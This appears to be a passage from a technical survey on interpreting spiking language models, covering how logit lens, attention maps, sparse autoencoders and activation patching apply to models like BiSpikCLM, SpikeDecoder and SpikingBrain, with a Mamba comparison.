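*Matterhorn* (2026) converts LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 4-bit weights and activations into spiking models that use a first-spike code. The basic conversion reproduces the 4-bit model exactly, so a finding about the activations of one also holds for the other. The versions with the fewest spikes are not exact, and in the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.74 to 13.25.

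### Neurons that add up spikes over time

*BiSpikCLM* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the spiking networks in earlier sections. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with binary spikes and runs for two or four time steps. Only the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix use dense continuous arithmetic. With four time steps, the largest version, which has 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 42.19 per cent on eight reasoning and question-answering tests. OPT-1.3B, a conventional model of the same size, averaged 49.73 per cent.

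The time steps are separate from the order of the tokens. Each token has its own voltages, which carry information from one time step to the next, while attention moves information between tokens.

Guo and colleagues trained BiSpikCLM to imitate an OPT model, partly by making the time averages of its spikes resemble the OPT model's attention and hidden features. This encourages a rate code but doesn't guarantee one, because leaky neurons, like the pair detector described earlier, can respond differently to inputs with the same average.

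*SpikeDecoder* (Beger, Walter and Knoll, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with about 2.8 million parameters, that predicts text one character at a time. The model receives the same input at every time step, so the input contains no timing information. Its neurons leak and reset, but the connections that bypass each block carry floating-point numbers.

According to Beger and colleagues, SpikeGPT (2023) was the first spiking model trained directly to generate language. It has up to 216 million parameters and is based on RWKV, a recurrent design without self-attention. Its spikes are binary, but it still relies on floating-point multiplication. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that SpikeGPT also keeps exponentials and divisions similar to those in softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1.

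### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the output matrix turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix after a middle layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. This works only if the running vector keeps roughly the same meaning from layer to layer.

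SpikingBrain takes this structure from Qwen, so the logit lens should work much as usual. SpikeDecoder also has a continuous residual stream and depends heavily on it. When Beger and colleagues made the residual connection around the feedforward part spiking, accuracy on the training text fell from 78.5 to 41.6 per cent. It fell to 18.1 per cent when they made the connection around the attention part spiking as well.

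The method needs one change for SpikeDecoder, because the model has a layer of spiking neurons before its output matrix. The analyst has to pass the middle layer's vectors from every time step through those neurons, combine the steps as the model does, and then apply the matrix. The model gives scores instead of probabilities, but the scores are enough to rank the characters.

BiSpikCLM has a normal output matrix, but its hidden features are spikes. Its training procedure also learns a mapping from the time-averaged features to those of its teacher, OPT. An analyst who kept this mapping could apply OPT's output matrix to the mapped features. This would show what the *teacher* would predict from them, which may differ from how the spiking model uses the original features.

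### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. Softmax attention computes this map directly, with each token's weights summing to 1. SpikingBrain-7B has such maps in half its layers, but they cover only a sliding window of about 4,000 tokens. SpikingBrain2.0 has them in 10 of its 36 layers. In nine of these, the model first selects a few blocks of text and computes attention only over them, so the analyst also needs to record which blocks it selected.

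The other layers use linear attention, which stores earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix and never forms a map. For SpikingBrain-7B, the analyst can calculate one afterwards. Before the layer normalises its output, the weight that token t gives to an earlier token s is

a(t, s) = q_t · (g_(s+1) ⊙ … ⊙ g_t ⊙ k_s)

where q is a query vector, k is a key vector, g is a gate that controls how much of the memory to keep, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. SpikingBrain2.0 makes this harder, because each token updates only a few parts of the memory, and these layers also have a separate sliding-window branch.

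BiSpikCLM computes a binary attention map at each time step. It counts the entries where the query and key both spike, masks later tokens, and passes the counts through a spiking neuron. That neuron carries voltage from one step to the next, so a 1 in the map at step 2 may partly reflect a match at step 1. A token can also give every earlier token a weight of 1, or attend to none of them, because the weights don't have to sum to 1.

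Averaging spikes over four steps allows only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so weak attention easily disappears. Guo and colleagues also convert the teacher's attention weights into spikes for comparison. With a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a constant input below about 0.53 never causes a spike in four steps. Since softmax weights sum to 1, at most one earlier token could then cause a spike. A second part of the training objective compares the averages directly with the teacher's weights, which should help, but a weight of 0.1 still isn't close to any of the five possible values.

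SpikeDecoder also has attention without softmax. SpikeGPT has no self-attention, so an analyst would have to derive a map from its recurrent equations.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs vectors in which features add up and vary in strength. SpikingBrain's residual stream provides such vectors, so the usual training procedure applies. An SAE trained on the original Qwen model might also work on the converted one, but the extra training may have changed the features. Analysts can test this by substituting the SAE's reconstruction into the converted model and measuring the model's predictions. Extra training isn't a concern for the basic Matterhorn models if the SAE comes from the same 4-bit source.

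For BiSpikCLM, time averages are the simplest choice but lose the order of the spikes. Keeping every time step is practical because there are only four. A layer of 768 neurons then gives 3,072 entries per token, compared with 64,000 for a 128-neuron layer processing one spoken digit. But the features still share binary spikes, so adding them up remains a problem.

### Activation patching

To use patching, the analyst must be able to replace a state completely. In SpikingBrain, this means editing the activation before the model rounds it, then letting the model compute a new threshold and new spikes. Patching single spikes would change individual digits of the rounded activation, which is rarely a useful experiment.

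Patching a token's activation doesn't replace the information the model has stored about earlier tokens. SpikingBrain-7B stores this information in the state matrices of its linear-attention layers and in the keys and values of its sliding-window layers. To test whether the model retains a name from the start of a document, an analyst could replace the state matrices with those from a run that used a different name. If the name is still inside the window, the analyst would also need to patch the sliding-window keys and values.

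Interpreting BiSpikCLM and SpikeDecoder requires the precautions for spikes and voltages described earlier, such as replacing a layer's output at every time step. This is much easier with two to four time steps per token than with 500.

### What the model papers offer

No published study appears to have used a logit lens, an SAE or activation patching on a spiking language model. Papers introducing these models mostly plot activity. Guo and colleagues show each layer's firing rate with two, three, four and eight time steps, and firing patterns for individual tokens. With eight steps, they see more focused activity in deep layers and describe it as semantically richer. These plots show where neurons fire, but not what the activity represents or whether the prediction depends on it.

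They also compare the spiking model's weights with those of a conventional model. In one figure caption, they describe the spiking model's weights as more spread out, but their table gives a smaller standard deviation for 21 of the 24 weight matrices listed. Neither a wider nor a narrower spread would identify a feature or a circuit.

Beger and colleagues found that related characters, such as "u" and "v", have partly similar binary embeddings. This is a small finding about what the model represents at the input only.

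In a rough causal test of SpikingBrain2.0, Pan and colleagues ran its linear-attention layers with only one of their two branches. The model kept most of its ability with the linear branch alone but lost much of it with the sliding-window branch alone. This shows that the linear branch matters more overall, but not what either branch computes.

### Mamba as a test of recurrent state

The closest test of these tools on recurrent state used Mamba, a language model without spikes. Mamba carries a fixed-size hidden state from token to token. Old information in this state decays, as in a membrane potential, but the input controls how fast.

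In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a 130-million-parameter Mamba and grouped activation dimensions into candidate circuits. They copied each circuit's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and measured how the output changed. They also set the activations to zero and measured how much performance fell.

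| Circuits found with | Causal effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Probes | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The SAE-based circuits did better on all three measures, but Mohan and colleagues concluded that no circuit was sufficient alone. The results suggest that feature-finding and patching can locate activity with causal effects in a recurrent model. The scores would be easier to judge if compared with those for the same number of random dimensions. The SAE also compressed 768 activations into 230 features, whereas a normal SAE expands them into a larger dictionary, so the results provide little evidence about whether a normal SAE would separate overlapping features.

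The same tools can find different features in different models. Mohan and colleagues measured an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and found that just 5 per cent of features could transfer between them. A spiking model trained to imitate a transformer might share more features with it, but an analyst would have to test this.

The experiment only partly tests recurrent state, because it copied layer activations and not the hidden state that Mamba carries forward. It also can't test the difficulties that spikes add, because Mamba has no threshold or reset. Mamba takes one time step per token, while BiSpikCLM takes several.

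BiSpikCLM would be a good model for testing these differences because it shares its vocabulary with its OPT teacher. An analyst could give both models the same text and compare SAEs and patches layer by layer. Before that, they could run a simple timing test on the two-step version by swapping the order of the two steps for a random half of a layer's neurons, which leaves every spike count unchanged, and checking whether the predicted token changes. If the token rarely changes, time averages are probably a safe input for the tools at that layer.
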